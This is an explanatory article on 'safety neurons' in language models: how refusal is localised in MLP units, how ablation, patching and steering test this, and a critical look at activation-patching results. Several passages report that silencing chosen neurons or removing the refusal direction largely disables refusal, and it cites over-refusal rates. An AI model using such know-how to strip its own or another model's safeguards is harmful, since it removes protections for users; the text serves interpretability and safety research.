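# Safety neurons in aligned language models and their causal role in refusal

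## What is a safety neuron?

A safety neuron is a hidden unit in a language model whose activity influences how the model responds to harmful requests. Developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with, for example, poisoning or fraud. A chat model of modest size has several hundred thousand hidden units, and researchers want to know which of them cause refusals and how many are needed.

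To find safety neurons, researchers first select candidates by some rule, such as whether a neuron responds differently to harmful and harmless requests. They then alter those neurons while the model is running to see whether its answers change. The second step matters because a neuron can respond strongly to harmful requests without affecting the reply.

### Neurons inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and generates one token at a time. For each token it holds a vector, or list of numbers, called the residual stream. Each layer in turn reads from this vector and adds to it, so the residual stream is a running sum of the layers' contributions so far.

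A layer has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between tokens, so the last token of a prompt can carry information about a much earlier word. The MLP then processes each token separately. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) points out that an MLP neuron therefore cannot compare tokens or pick out the harmful one, and can only transform a safety signal that is already in the residual stream.

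Current models mostly use a gated MLP, which Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, write as

MLP(x) = W_down^T(σ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

Here x is the residual stream at one token, after attention has added its output. The weight matrices W_gate and W_up each turn x into a longer list with one entry per neuron. The function σ is often SiLU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The symbol ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, which gives each neuron's activation. Each neuron has a row in W_down, called its output vector. The MLP scales each output vector by its neuron's activation and adds up the results. The output vectors are fixed after training, but the activations change from token to token. Llama-2-7B, one of the models that Chen and colleagues studied, has a residual stream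 of 4,096 numbers and 11,008 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 352,256 neurons in all.

As a toy example of the arithmetic, suppose the residual stream is x = (1, 2), the MLP has three neurons, and σ is SiLU.

| Neuron | W_gate row | W_up row | Gate value, before → after SiLU | Up value | Activation | Output vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 0.5) | 3 → 2.86 | 1 | 2.86 | (1, 0) | (2.86, 0) |
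| 2 | (2, 0) | (1, −1) | 2 → 1.76 | −1 | −1.76 | (−0.5, 1) | (0.88, −1.76) |
| 3 | (1, −1) | (2, 0) | −1 → −0.27 | 2 | −0.54 | (0, −1) | (0, 0.54) |

The contributions sum to (3.74, −1.22), and the residual stream becomes (4.74, 0.78). Suppose that a larger first number makes a refusal more likely. Neuron 1 then contributes the most toward refusal. If a researcher sets its activation to zero, the first number drops by 2.86 and the stream becomes (1.88, 0.78). Neuron 2's output vector points away from refusal, but its activation is negative, so it also pushes toward refusal. In a real model, setting Neuron 1's activation to zero would also affect every later layer, so the effect on the reply can be larger or smaller than the direct effect of removing its vector.

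Attention also adds to the residual stream, but *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to focus on MLPs. The study measured how much each part of each layer shifts the model toward refusal words on harmful prompts compared with harmless ones, using 18 pairs of models from before and after safety and instruction training. In all 18 trained models, the MLPs contributed more to this shift than attention did, and training had increased the MLPs' contribution in every pair.

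### Three meanings of "neuron"

Papers on safety neurons do not all mean the same thing by "neuron". Chen and colleagues mean the MLP hidden unit described above, with its activation read just before W_down. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra, 2026) and *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) use the same definition. The latter also defends the single neuron as a meaningful unit of study against a long-standing view that it is too tangled to interpret.

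Other papers use "neuron" to mean a row of weights. *SafeNexus* (2026) defines it as a row of the up or gate projection but scores each row by the activation it produces, so in practice its definition is close to the hidden unit. *NeuroBreak* (2025) extends the word to a row of any parameter matrix in the model. One hidden unit has a row in each of three MLP matrices, so counting rows can give three times as many neurons as counting units.

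In the third use of the term, a neuron is any row or column of a parameter matrix, including the attention matrices. *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition and reports that 77% of the safety neurons it identified in Llama-2-7B-Chat were in attention. This result does not contradict studies that looked only at MLPs, since those studies could not have found safety neurons in attention.

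Percentages are hard to compare for the same reason, and because the selection rules differ. Zhao and colleagues keep the rows and columns whose removal changes the model's internal state by more than a threshold on every harmful query, and report that switching off about 0.5% of neurons breaks refusal. Herring and colleagues take the 0.1% of MLP neurons whose average activation differs most between harmful and harmless prompts. Chen and colleagues take the 20,000 neurons with the highest change score, which measures how much a neuron's activation changed during safety training. These make up between 2.9% and 5.7% of the neurons in their three models. From here on, "neuron" means an MLP hidden unit unless otherwise stated.

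### Base, SFT and DPO models

Developers build a chat model in stages. Pretraining on a large body of text yields a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to imitate example conversations. Direct preference optimization (DPO) comes last. It trains the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Unlike reinforcement learning from human feedback, it doesn't need a separate reward model. Released "instruct" and "chat" models have usually gone through several stages, so comparing a base model with its instruct version can't show which stage caused a difference between them.

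Base models rarely refuse. When Herring and colleagues asked a small Llama base model about picking locks, it repeated the question over and over, while the instruct version declined in a sentence. On 100 harmful prompts, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B refused 4% of the time and the instruct version 88.9%. The gap was narrower for Qwen2.5-72B, which refused 35.4% of the time as a base model and 65.7% after training.

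Chen and colleagues put three base models through both later stages, with general conversations for SFT and a harmlessness dataset for DPO. They rated the replies with a cost score, a trained model's estimate of how unsafe a reply is, on which lower numbers are safer. On the question set BeaverTails the averages were:

| Model | Base | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.2 | −2.4 | −11.8 |
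| Mistral-7B | −1.6 | −7.6 | −13.5 |
| Gemma-7B | 1.1 | −8.2 | −13.6 |

SFT helped here because the conversations happened to include some safe replies, but it didn't help reliably. On HarmBench, a harder set of harmful requests, Mistral's score worsened from −1.1 to 3.7 after SFT, then improved to −6.1 after DPO.

A model can also refuse more often without getting better at judging what to refuse. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained Llama-3.1-8B with either SFT or ORPO, another method that learns from preferred and rejected answers. Unsafe replies on the StrongREJECT benchmark fell from 65.5% in the base model to 34.3% with SFT and 1.2% with ORPO. But the SFT model also refused 59.6% of a set of harmless questions that look dangerous, compared with 34.4% for ORPO and 6.0% for the base model. The two methods used different mixes of data, so the training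 objective may not account for the whole difference. Researchers who test neurons only on harmful prompts therefore cannot tell a neuron that responds to harm from one that makes the model refuse everything.

### What an intervention can prove

A set of neurons is necessary for refusal if the model stops refusing without it. It is sufficient if changing that set alone makes the model refuse when it otherwise would not. A set can meet one condition without the other. For example, if two groups of neurons can each trigger refusal independently, each is sufficient but neither is necessary. Papers also use both terms for the same result. When silencing a neuron ends refusal, some report that the neuron is necessary for refusal, and others that silencing it is sufficient for compliance.

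Silencing, or ablating, a neuron means setting its activation to zero to test whether refusal depends on it. A clear drop in refusal is good evidence that it does, but the absence of a drop is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because other parts of the model may compensate for the loss. Zero is also not always a neutral value. If neuron 2 in the toy case stood at −1.76 on every prompt, harmful or not, it would carry no information about harm, but silencing it would remove a constant contribution that later layers may depend on. Herring and colleagues use a graded version, multiplying activations by a number, where zero silences the neuron, one leaves it unchanged and anything larger than one amplifies it.

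Pinning holds a neuron at a fixed value. With neuron 1 pinned at −5, the first number in the toy stream falls to −3.12, well below the 1.88 that silencing gives. The neuron now pushes against refusal, which it never did when it was not pinned. Pinning can therefore show that a neuron can affect the reply, but it is poor evidence about what the neuron does in normal operation. Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026) found in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* that constant values far outside the natural range also lowered general ability.

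Patching replaces a neuron's activation with the value it took in another run, either of the same model on a different prompt or of a different version of the model on the same prompt. In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) copy activations from a harmful prompt into a harmless one and treat a resulting refusal as proof that the neurons are sufficient for refusal. To test whether they are necessary, they silence the same neurons. Because a reply runs over many tokens, Chen and colleagues developed dynamic activation patching, which copies new values from the second model at every generated token. Patching is less artificial than pinning because it uses values that the neurons really take, but those values may still be unusual in combination with the receiving model's other activations.

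Steering adds a chosen vector to the residual stream. Because the residual stream sums the contributions of all components, steering does not show which neurons normally supply that vector.

All of these experiments need a control, because altering thousands of neurons may disturb a model regardless of which neurons are chosen. When Zhao and colleagues switched off the neurons they had selected in Llama-2-7B-Chat, the rate of harmful replies rose from 4.2% to 87.2%, compared with only 6.0% for an equal number of random neurons. Chen and colleagues use a stricter control, in which the random set has the same number of neurons in each layer as the tested set. Without that match, a difference might come from the layers rather than the neurons. Even this control is imperfect, because safety neurons tend to be chosen for large activations or large changes. Random neurons will mostly be less active,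 so silencing or patching them disturbs the model less to begin with.

### How researchers measure refusal

The simplest measure is keyword matching, in which a program counts a reply as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as an apology. It misses refusals that are worded differently. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that, on human-labeled replies to 50 harmful instructions, keyword matching caught 36% of the refusals, while a safety classifier caught 84%. Keyword matching can also count replies that aren't refusals. When Herring and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-72B at full strength, the measured refusal rate rose from 65.7% to 98%, but much of the output had become repetitive text that the program wrongly counted as refusals.

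A safety classifier, such as Meta's Llama Guard, is a model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. A model judge is a general language model that grades replies by written instructions. Both assess content, so a reply can pass as safe because it is useless or off topic. The cost score has the same weakness, but it gives a graded number and agrees fairly well with other raters. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of −0.77 between the cost score and GPT-4's harmlessness grades, where a higher grade means a safer reply.

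Researchers can measure the first-token logit gap without generating a full reply. Before producing each token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit. Liu and colleagues average the scores of tokens that typically open a refusal, such as "Sorry", and subtract the average for tokens that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure". A positive gap predicts refusal, and this prediction was correct for 94–100% of harmful prompts in three model families. After an intervention, the opening words may be a less reliable guide to the rest of the reply. When Liu and colleagues silenced 50 neurons, the form of the reply changed on 80% of 520 harmful prompts, but only three replies contained harmful help.

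Careful judges also disagree with each other. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) compared seven of them on the same replies and found a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.23, where 0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is complete agreement. Agreement between one pair of judges was 0.668, but between StrongREJECT and a judge built on Claude it was only 0.033. A reported fall in refusal is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used, and a study that uses two different kinds of measure provides better evidence than one that uses a single measure on many prompts.

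### The refusal direction

Much of the work on safety neurons tries to refine a result about the residual stream as a whole. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) recorded the residual stream of 13 open chat models on harmful and harmless instructions and averaged each group. They called the difference between the two averages the refusal direction. Removing the stream's component along this direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding the vector made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying it could be dangerous. They concluded that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal. They checked the replies with Llama Guard as well as keyword matching, which cannot tell a harmful answer from an incoherent one.

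*Minionese* (2026) reviews evidence that families of directions can control refusal, and that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) derived directions from 11 kinds of refusal. Many of these directions were far apart, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 would mean the same direction. Steering along any of them still raised refusal in much the same way, and the differences were mainly in the style of the refusal.

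We can identify which parts of the model produce a direction in the residual stream by calculating each neuron's share of it. For the refusal direction, this is easy to do by multiplying the neuron's output vector by its activation and taking the component along that direction. *From Detection to Refusal* selects its safety neurons by this quantity. In the toy case, where the refusal direction is (1, 0), the shares are 2.86, 0.88 and 0. Herring and colleagues claim that in real models fewer than 0.1% of the MLP neurons produce the direction. Their evidence is that silencing those neurons reduces refusal, which shows that the neurons affect refusal but not how much of the direction they supply.

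## Does copying a small set of neuron activations from an aligned model make an unaligned one safe?

Chen and colleagues copied activations from a DPO model into the base and SFT versions of the same model as they generated replies, and measured how much safer the replies became. Copying the activations of 20,000 neurons, between 3% and 6% of the total, gave the SFT models most of the DPO models' safety and the base models a good part of it. The exact share depends on the benchmark and the method of calculation, and the training method they chose made this kind of result more likely.

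*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, is a revised version of a study released in June 2024. It claims in its abstract that copying the activations of about 5% of neurons restores over 90% of safety performance on various red-teaming benchmarks, which are sets of prompts meant to provoke harmful replies.

### Ranking neurons by how much training changed them

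The first step, activation contrasting, ranks neurons by how much their activations change after safety training. Chen and colleagues had the SFT model reply to 200 prompts in up to 256 tokens each, then ran the DPO model on the same prompts and replies. Because both models read the same text, any difference in a neuron's activation comes from the training. The replies gave about 40,000 pairs of activations for each neuron.

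The change score of neuron i is the root mean square of these differences:

S_i = √( Σ (a_i^SFT − a_i^DPO)² / N )

Here a_i is the neuron's activation in each model, the sum runs over all the reply tokens, and N is the number of those tokens. For one neuron and a reply of three tokens, the calculation could look like this:

| Token | Activation in SFT model | Activation in DPO model | Difference | Squared |
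|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.04 |

The squares add up to 0.14. Dividing by three gives 0.047, and the square root of that is about 0.22. Squaring keeps positive and negative differences from canceling out, as they partly do in the plain average of 0.07. It also gives more weight to rare but large changes. A neuron that changes by 1 at one token in 100 and nowhere else scores 0.1, the same as a neuron that changes by 0.1 at every token. This weighting is useful for studying refusal, which may depend on a few tokens at the start of the reply.

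A score of 0.22 would be very high. In Llama-2-7B, only 876 of the 341,248 neurons that Chen and colleagues counted scored above 0.1. The cutoff for the top 20,000 was about 0.035 in all three of their models.

The change score measures the size of a change but not its effect. Two neurons that change equally get the same score, even if one has a longer output vector and so alters the residual stream more. A high score may also have nothing to do with safety, since DPO can alter a model's tone or the length of its replies, and neurons involved in those changes would score highly too. The ranking therefore only identifies candidates, which the second step tests.

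### Copying activations at every token

In ordinary activation patching, a researcher replaces some activations once and measures how the probability of the next token changes. This works well for tasks with a single correct answer, such as completing a fact. It is less suitable for safety, because a reply may run to hundreds of tokens and there are many safe ways to word it. Dynamic activation patching repeats the replacement for every token of the reply.

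Suppose someone asks the SFT version of Llama-2-7B for help stealing an ambulance. The researcher first runs the DPO model on the request and records the activations of the 20,000 chosen neurons. The researcher then runs the SFT model on the same request, replacing its values for those neurons with the recorded ones. Its attention layers and its other 332,256 neurons work as usual, although their input from the residual stream now includes the effects of the copied values. The SFT model produces one token, say "I". The researcher adds "I" to the end of the request and runs both models again, copying a new set of activations to get the second token, and repeats this until the reply is complete.

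The patched model writes the entire reply, and the DPO model only supplies activations for the text written so far. If the patched model starts to comply, those activations are computed on a half-written harmful answer that the DPO model would probably not have started itself.

### The models and the tests

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. For SFT they used 110,046 conversations between people and chatbots from ShareGPT. For DPO they used 42,537 examples from HH-RLHF-Harmless, in which people tried to get harmful answers from a model and compared pairs of its replies. The 200 prompts they used to rank neurons also came from this dataset. The top 20,000 neurons made up 5.7% of all neurons in Llama-2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma.

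They then tested the patched models on 200 prompts from each of four other collections: BeaverTails, HarmBench, RedTeam and JailbreakLLMs. RedTeam contains prompts that people wrote to provoke harmful replies. JailbreakLLMs contains jailbreaks, which are prompts that people designed to get around safety training, gathered from four online platforms over six months. None of these collections supplied prompts for the ranking, so the results show whether the neurons matter beyond the data used to select them.

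The cost score covered the first 128 tokens of each reply. Chen and colleagues treat zero as the border between harmful and harmless. The SFT version of Llama-2 scored 23.4 for a list of pranks to play on a senile person and −19.6 for a refusal to help steal an ambulance.

They also measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles. Perplexity rises when a model gets worse at predicting the next token, so a large increase would mean that patching had damaged the model's language ability.

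| Model | BeaverTails | RedTeam | HarmBench | JailbreakLLMs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-2-7B** | | | | | |
| Base | 2.2 | 5.7 | 8.0 | 1.1 | 5.1 |
| Base, patched | −7.2 | −5.5 | −4.7 | −8.3 | 5.6 |
| SFT | −2.4 | −2.9 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 5.4 |
| SFT, patched | −12.0 | −12.2 | −8.0 | −7.6 | 5.4 |
| DPO | −11.8 | −11.8 | −11.0 | −10.5 | 5.5 |
| **Mistral-7B** | | | | | |
| Base | −1.6 | −4.8 | −1.1 | 3.2 | 4.9 |
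| Base, patched | −9.4 | −10.1 | −7.7 | −8.3 | 5.1 |
| SFT | −7.6 | −7.3 | 3.7 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| SFT, patched | −13.3 | −12.6 | −4.3 | −6.0 | 5.3 |
| DPO | −13.5 | −13.4 | −6.1 | −8.2 | 5.3 |
| **Gemma-7B** | | | | | |
| Base | 1.1 | 0.4 | 7.8 | 1.1 | 6.6 |
| Base, patched | −8.1 | −8.9 | −1.2 | −7.5 | 7.0 |
| SFT | −8.2 | −9.8 | 1.0 | −1.6 | 7.5 |
| SFT, patched | −12.6 | −12.7 | −8.1 | −8.5 | 7.6 |
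| DPO | −13.6 | −14.1 | −11.9 | −10.6 | 7.9 |

Patching lowered the cost score in all 24 cases. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the patched base model scored safer than the unpatched SFT model, although it had not been trained to hold a conversation. The effect on SFT models was stable when Chen and colleagues repeated the training five times with different random seeds.

These averages don't show how many individual replies were safe. An average of −8, for example, could come from 73% refusals as clear as the one about the ambulance and 27% replies as bad as the list of pranks. Useless replies can also get low cost scores, and they are a particular concern in base models.

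Perplexity on Wikipedia articles rose by at most 0.1 in the SFT models and 0.5 in the base models, so the patched models could still predict ordinary text. But perplexity doesn't measure whether a model has started to refuse harmless requests. The patched models may well have done so, because the neurons that matter for safety overlap heavily with those that matter for helpfulness.

### How much of the safety does patching restore?

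The claim of "over 90%" fits the table if you divide the patched SFT models' cost scores by the DPO models' scores, which gives 102%, 99% and 93% on BeaverTails. But this ratio is misleading because the unpatched models don't start from zero. By the same calculation, the SFT version of Gemma has 60% of the DPO model's safety before patching.

A better measure is the share of the gap that patching closes, which is the improvement from patching divided by the improvement from switching to the DPO model. On HarmBench, patching lowered the score of the SFT version of Llama-2 from 5.0 to −8.0, an improvement of 13. The DPO model scored −11.0, an improvement of 16, so patching closed 81% of the gap. A value above 100% means the patched model scored as safer than the DPO model.

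Chen and colleagues adopted this measure in the conference version and added a fourth model, Qwen2.5-3B. An unsigned Papernotes summary of that version, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, gives the new percentages. In the table below, the first number in each cell is calculated from the 2024 cost scores and the second comes from the summary.

| Patched model | BeaverTails | RedTeam | HarmBench | JailbreakLLMs |
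|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 SFT | 102 / 101 | 104 / 101 | 81 / 76 | 80 / 73 |
| Mistral SFT | 97 / 90 | 87 / 80 | 82 / 74 | 74 / 75 |
| Gemma SFT | 81 / 96 | 67 / 84 | 71 / 79 | 77 / 89 |
| Qwen2.5 SFT | – / 83 | – / 81 | – / 68 | – / 83 |
| Llama-2 base | 67 / 56 | 64 / 65 | 67 / 63 | 81 / 78 |
| Mistral base | 66 / 71 | 62 / 63 | 132 / 134 | 101 / 103 |
| Gemma base | 63 / – | 64 / – | 46 / – | 74 / – |

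For SFT models, the average is about 84% in the first version, where only three of 12 values are above 90%, and 83% in the second, where only three of 16 are. None of these six values comes from HarmBench or JailbreakLLMs, the two benchmarks on which the SFT models were least safe to begin with. The neurons clearly have a large effect, but "over 90% across various benchmarks" overstates it.

Patching usually closed less of the gap in base models than in SFT models. The exceptions are Mistral on HarmBench and JailbreakLLMs and, by a smaller margin, Llama-2 on JailbreakLLMs. Mistral's patched base model scored as safer than the DPO model on HarmBench (−7.7 against −6.1) and about level with it on JailbreakLLMs (−8.3 against −8.2). SFT had made Mistral less safe on HarmBench, so part of DPO's effect went to offsetting that. The patched base model took the DPO model's activations in the chosen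 neurons but was otherwise unchanged, so it may have avoided some of the damage from SFT. This can't explain the JailbreakLLMs result, because SFT had made Mistral safer on that benchmark. On both benchmarks, the patched base model may also have written more replies that were too poor to be harmful.

### Random and lower-ranked neurons

To test whether the ranking mattered, Chen and colleagues also copied activations from random sets of 20,000 neurons in the DPO model. Each random set had the same number of neurons in each layer as the safety set, because the safety neurons cluster in some layers, mostly deep ones in Llama-2 and Mistral and mostly the first and last in Gemma. The random sets had no visible effect on the cost score. If random and selected neurons worked equally well, the chance of seeing a difference this large would be at most about one in 870,000.

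They also tested sets of 20,000 neurons from successively lower positions in the ranking. The effect on safety fell quickly as the change scores got smaller, so the ranking does put the most influential neurons near the top.

Both controls are weak, however, because most neurons barely changed between the SFT and DPO models. In Llama-2, about 94% of neurons have change scores below the cutoff of roughly 0.035, so copying a random neuron usually replaces an activation with a nearly identical one. The controls show that the large changes are the ones that matter, but not that equally large changes in other neurons would leave safety unaffected.

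Chen and colleagues also ranked the neurons using other prompts, including some about reasoning and some that were simply requests for help. The sets chosen with safety-related prompts made the models safest. This suggests that the effect depends on which neurons change when the model handles harmful requests, and not only on how much the model changes overall.

Safety improved gradually as the researchers copied more neurons, and they stopped at 20,000 because the SFT models had by then passed their 90% mark. "About 5%" is therefore the share of neurons that was enough to reach a chosen target, and a stricter target would have required more.

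For the conference version, Chen and colleagues also copied neurons picked by two other methods. One was pruning, which finds the parts of a model that matter for a task and removes either those parts or the rest, and the other was Zhao and colleagues' SN-Tune. According to Papernotes, copying these neurons typically closed between −10% and 30% of the gap, where a negative value means that the model became less safe. The neurons may still be important, because a model can rely on a neuron that DPO barely changed, and copying that neuron's activation from the DPO model would have almost no effect.

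### Changing the rule for ranking

The standard ranking compares the SFT and DPO models on replies that the SFT model wrote. Chen and colleagues tried several alternatives on Llama-2, each time copying the top 20,000 neurons. The cost scores after patching were:

| Models compared | Text used for ranking | Base, BeaverTails | Base, HarmBench | SFT, BeaverTails | SFT, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
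| SFT and DPO | SFT replies (standard) | −7.2 | −4.7 | −12.0 | −8.0 |
| SFT and DPO | DPO replies | −7.9 | −3.9 | −11.8 | −7.9 |
| Base and DPO | Base replies | −10.4 | −7.4 | −10.3 | −5.4 |
| Base and DPO | DPO replies | −9.2 | −3.0 | −10.6 | −7.3 |
| SFT and DPO | All prompt tokens | −4.2 | −2.6 | −9.2 | −3.0 |
| SFT and DPO | Last prompt token | −1.8 | 4.5 | −11.3 | −8.0 |

The third row helps explain why patching seemed to work less well in base models. The standard ranking leaves out neurons that changed during SFT but not during DPO, and a base model may need those as well. When the researchers ranked neurons by comparing the base model with the DPO model, patching closed 90% of the gap on BeaverTails and 81% on HarmBench, up from 67% on both. The same neurons worked less well in the SFT model. The best set therefore depends on which model receives the activations, so no fixed group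 of 20,000 neurons contains a model's safety.

The last row shows the results of ranking neurons by their activations at the end of the prompt, before the reply begins. This ranking works nearly as well as the standard method for the SFT model, but it hardly works for the base model on HarmBench, where the score improved only from 8.0 to 4.5. An SFT model has already learned to answer in the form of a reply, so the differences that lead to a refusal may be visible before its first word. A base model may need continued correction as it writes. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, though, and Gemma didn't follow the same pattern as the other models.

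### The training method favored MLP neurons

Chen and colleagues trained their models with (IA)³, which uses fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning. It freezes the model's weights, all of which full fine-tuning would adjust, and learns a multiplier for each chosen activation. They applied it only to MLP neurons. If neuron 1 in the earlier toy example has an activation of 2.86 and training gives it a multiplier of 1.2, its activation becomes 3.43. For Llama-2, the method learns one multiplier per neuron, and the total number of multipliers is about 0.005% of the model's parameter count.

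Keeping the weights fixed during training is useful here because each neuron then has the same output vector in the base, SFT and DPO models. An activation copied from one model to another therefore makes the same direct contribution to the residual stream in both. If training had also changed the output vectors, the copied activation might have made a different contribution in the receiving model.

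The training still worked fairly well. On BeaverTails, the DPO version of Llama-2 scored −11.8, while Meta's conventionally trained Llama-2-7B-Chat scored −13.97.

But (IA)³ also determined part of the result in advance, because the three versions of each model differ only in their MLP multipliers. Safety training could not change the attention weights, so copying the activations of every MLP neuron would turn the SFT model into an exact replica of the DPO model. The study therefore can't show what share of an ordinary chat model's safety depends on MLP neurons. Zhao and colleagues, who define neurons more broadly, found most of their safety neurons in attention.

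The training method did not guarantee that so few neurons would be enough. Every neuron had its own multiplier, so DPO could have spread the change evenly among them. But (IA)³ may have made the change look more concentrated. A multiplier of 1.2 changes an activation of 5 by 1, but an activation of 0.1 by only 0.02. Neurons that were already very active therefore tend to have the highest change scores, even if training adjusted all the multipliers by similar amounts.

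### What the copied activations carry with them

Patching also requires the aligned model to run alongside the unaligned one for every token, so anyone who can do it already has a safe model they could use instead. Dynamic activation patching is therefore currently useful for studying safety training but can't replace it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest looking for ways to obtain the activations without an aligned model.

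A neuron in a late layer of the DPO model reads a residual stream shaped by all the earlier layers, including the 95% or so of neurons outside the chosen set. Its activation therefore reflects the changes to those neurons as well as its own multiplier. When the researcher copies that activation, the SFT model receives the combined result. The experiment shows that the activations of the chosen neurons are sufficient to restore most of the safety, but it doesn't show that the changes training made to them would be sufficient alone.

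(IA)³ makes it simple to separate the two. A researcher could give the SFT model the DPO multipliers for the 20,000 neurons and leave the others unchanged. The model would then run without receiving anything from the DPO model's other neurons. If it became just as safe, the case for these neurons would be much stronger.

The patching results also don't show whether the neurons are necessary. Chen and colleagues conclude that safety alignment relies on them, but copying their activations into an unaligned model can't show what happens when an aligned model loses them. They preferred patching to silencing the neurons because it avoids the Hydra effect, in which other parts of a model compensate for a silenced one.

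They also don't explain how the neurons make a reply safer. A common way to interpret a neuron is to check which tokens its output vector makes more likely. For the top safety neurons in Llama-2, these included food words, conjunctions and closing brackets, which have no obvious connection to harm or refusal. The neurons may work mainly by influencing later layers, or in combinations that are hard to detect by examining one neuron at a time.

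### Evidence from other models

Chen and colleagues say they don't know how full fine-tuning would affect their findings. They cite a 2024 study of GPT-2 by Lee, Bai and colleagues, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, as a reason for optimism. In that study, DPO left the weights of many neurons linked to toxic language almost unchanged and mainly reduced their activations. If DPO generally works like this, copying activations should capture most of its effect even when training can change the weights. But GPT-2 is a small, old model, and avoiding toxic language is a much narrower task than refusing harmful requests.

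The closest result in larger models is also about toxicity. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) measures how much each neuron pushes the residual stream in a direction associated with toxic text, and how DPO changes that push. The study sorts the neurons that moved away from toxicity into four groups and copies their activations from the DPO model into the pretrained one. In every model tested, each added group lowered toxicity further. Copying all four groups reduced the pretrained model's toxicity to about the DPO model's level or below.

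*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* also includes a more informative control than random neurons. DPO had made some neurons push further toward toxicity, and copying their activations made the output more toxic. These neurons and the toxicity-reducing ones had both changed during training, yet copying them had opposite effects, so the result can't come from disturbing the network alone. This supports the general idea that copied activations can reproduce what DPO does. It offers less support for the claim that about 5% of neurons are enough, because the study grouped neurons by the direction of their change and did not look for the smallest set that works.

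To test that claim under full fine-tuning, which can change both attention and MLP weights, researchers would need to repeat the search for a small set of neurons. They would also have to account for changes in the neurons' output vectors. Suppose training changes a neuron's output vector from (1, 0) to (0, 1) but leaves its activation at 2. The neuron's change score would be zero, and copying its activation would do nothing, even though its contribution to the residual stream had changed from (2, 0) to (0, 2).

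## Do different ways of finding safety neurons pick the same ones?

Different methods mostly pick different neurons. Researchers rank neurons with a rule called a selector, and two selectors can pick largely different parts of a model, both of which affect how often it refuses.

Some selectors, such as the change score, compare two models on the same text, while others compare harmful and harmless prompts in a single model. A neuron that responded strongly to harmful requests before safety training, and still responds in the same way, would have a change score of zero but separate the two kinds of prompt well. Another neuron may have become more active on every prompt during training, which gives it a high change score even though it doesn't separate the prompts at all.

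Comparing prompts is often more practical, because it doesn't require a copy of the model from before safety training. But harmful and harmless prompts also differ in topic, so a neuron that responds to the subject of weapons may rank highly even if it has no effect on refusal.

### Rules based on activations

Herring and colleagues record each MLP neuron's activation at the last token of the prompt and calculate

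δ_i = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

The rule keeps the neurons with the largest differences in either direction, except those among the most active on at least 80% of varied prompts. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, 87% of the top 200 neurons were in the last three of the 16 layers. The share was almost as high for prompts about capital cities (86.5%) and subject–verb agreement (82.5%), so this late position isn't specific to refusal. The rule may favor layers where activations are larger, since it ignores how much each neuron affects the output.

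Zhao and colleagues measure how far a layer's output moves when they remove a neuron:

‖h_without i(x) − h(x)‖

Here h(x) is the layer's output for the query x, and the bars mean the length of the difference. Removing an MLP neuron subtracts its activation times its output vector, so its score is the size of the activation times the length of the output vector. The rule doesn't subtract the score on harmless queries, so it can also pick neurons that the model needs for any text. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the neurons it picked in the early layers mattered most for refusal. This is nearly the opposite of what Herring and colleagues found, although the two teams also used different models and definitions of a neuron.

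### Rules that estimate a neuron's effect

Attribution methods estimate how much each neuron contributes to a chosen output, such as the logit gap between refusal and compliance. The simplest method multiplies the neuron's activation by the gradient, the change in the output per unit of activation. If the activation is 2 and each extra unit raises the logit gap by 0.5, the neuron scores 1.

This can fail when the effect levels off. Suppose a neuron raises the gap by up to 1, and raising its activation above 1 has no further effect. At an activation of 3 the gradient is zero, so the neuron scores zero, although silencing it would lower the gap by 1. Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient over small steps from a baseline, usually zero, to the real activation. The average here is 1/3, and multiplying it by the activation of 3 gives the correct score of 1.

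Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the output score among the units that fed into it, roughly in proportion to their contributions, then repeats this layer by layer back through the model. It needs about one backward pass, while integrated gradients needs one for each integration step.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses gradient-based attribution to find about 100 MLP neurons that are enough to control subject–verb agreement. But a ranking doesn't determine how many neurons to keep. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (2025) ranks neurons by integrated gradients, then chooses the cutoff by intervening on sets of different sizes, from 0.1% to 5% of the neurons.

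The three invented neurons below show how much the rules can differ in their rankings. Each neuron has an output vector of length 1, and the highest score under each rule is in bold.

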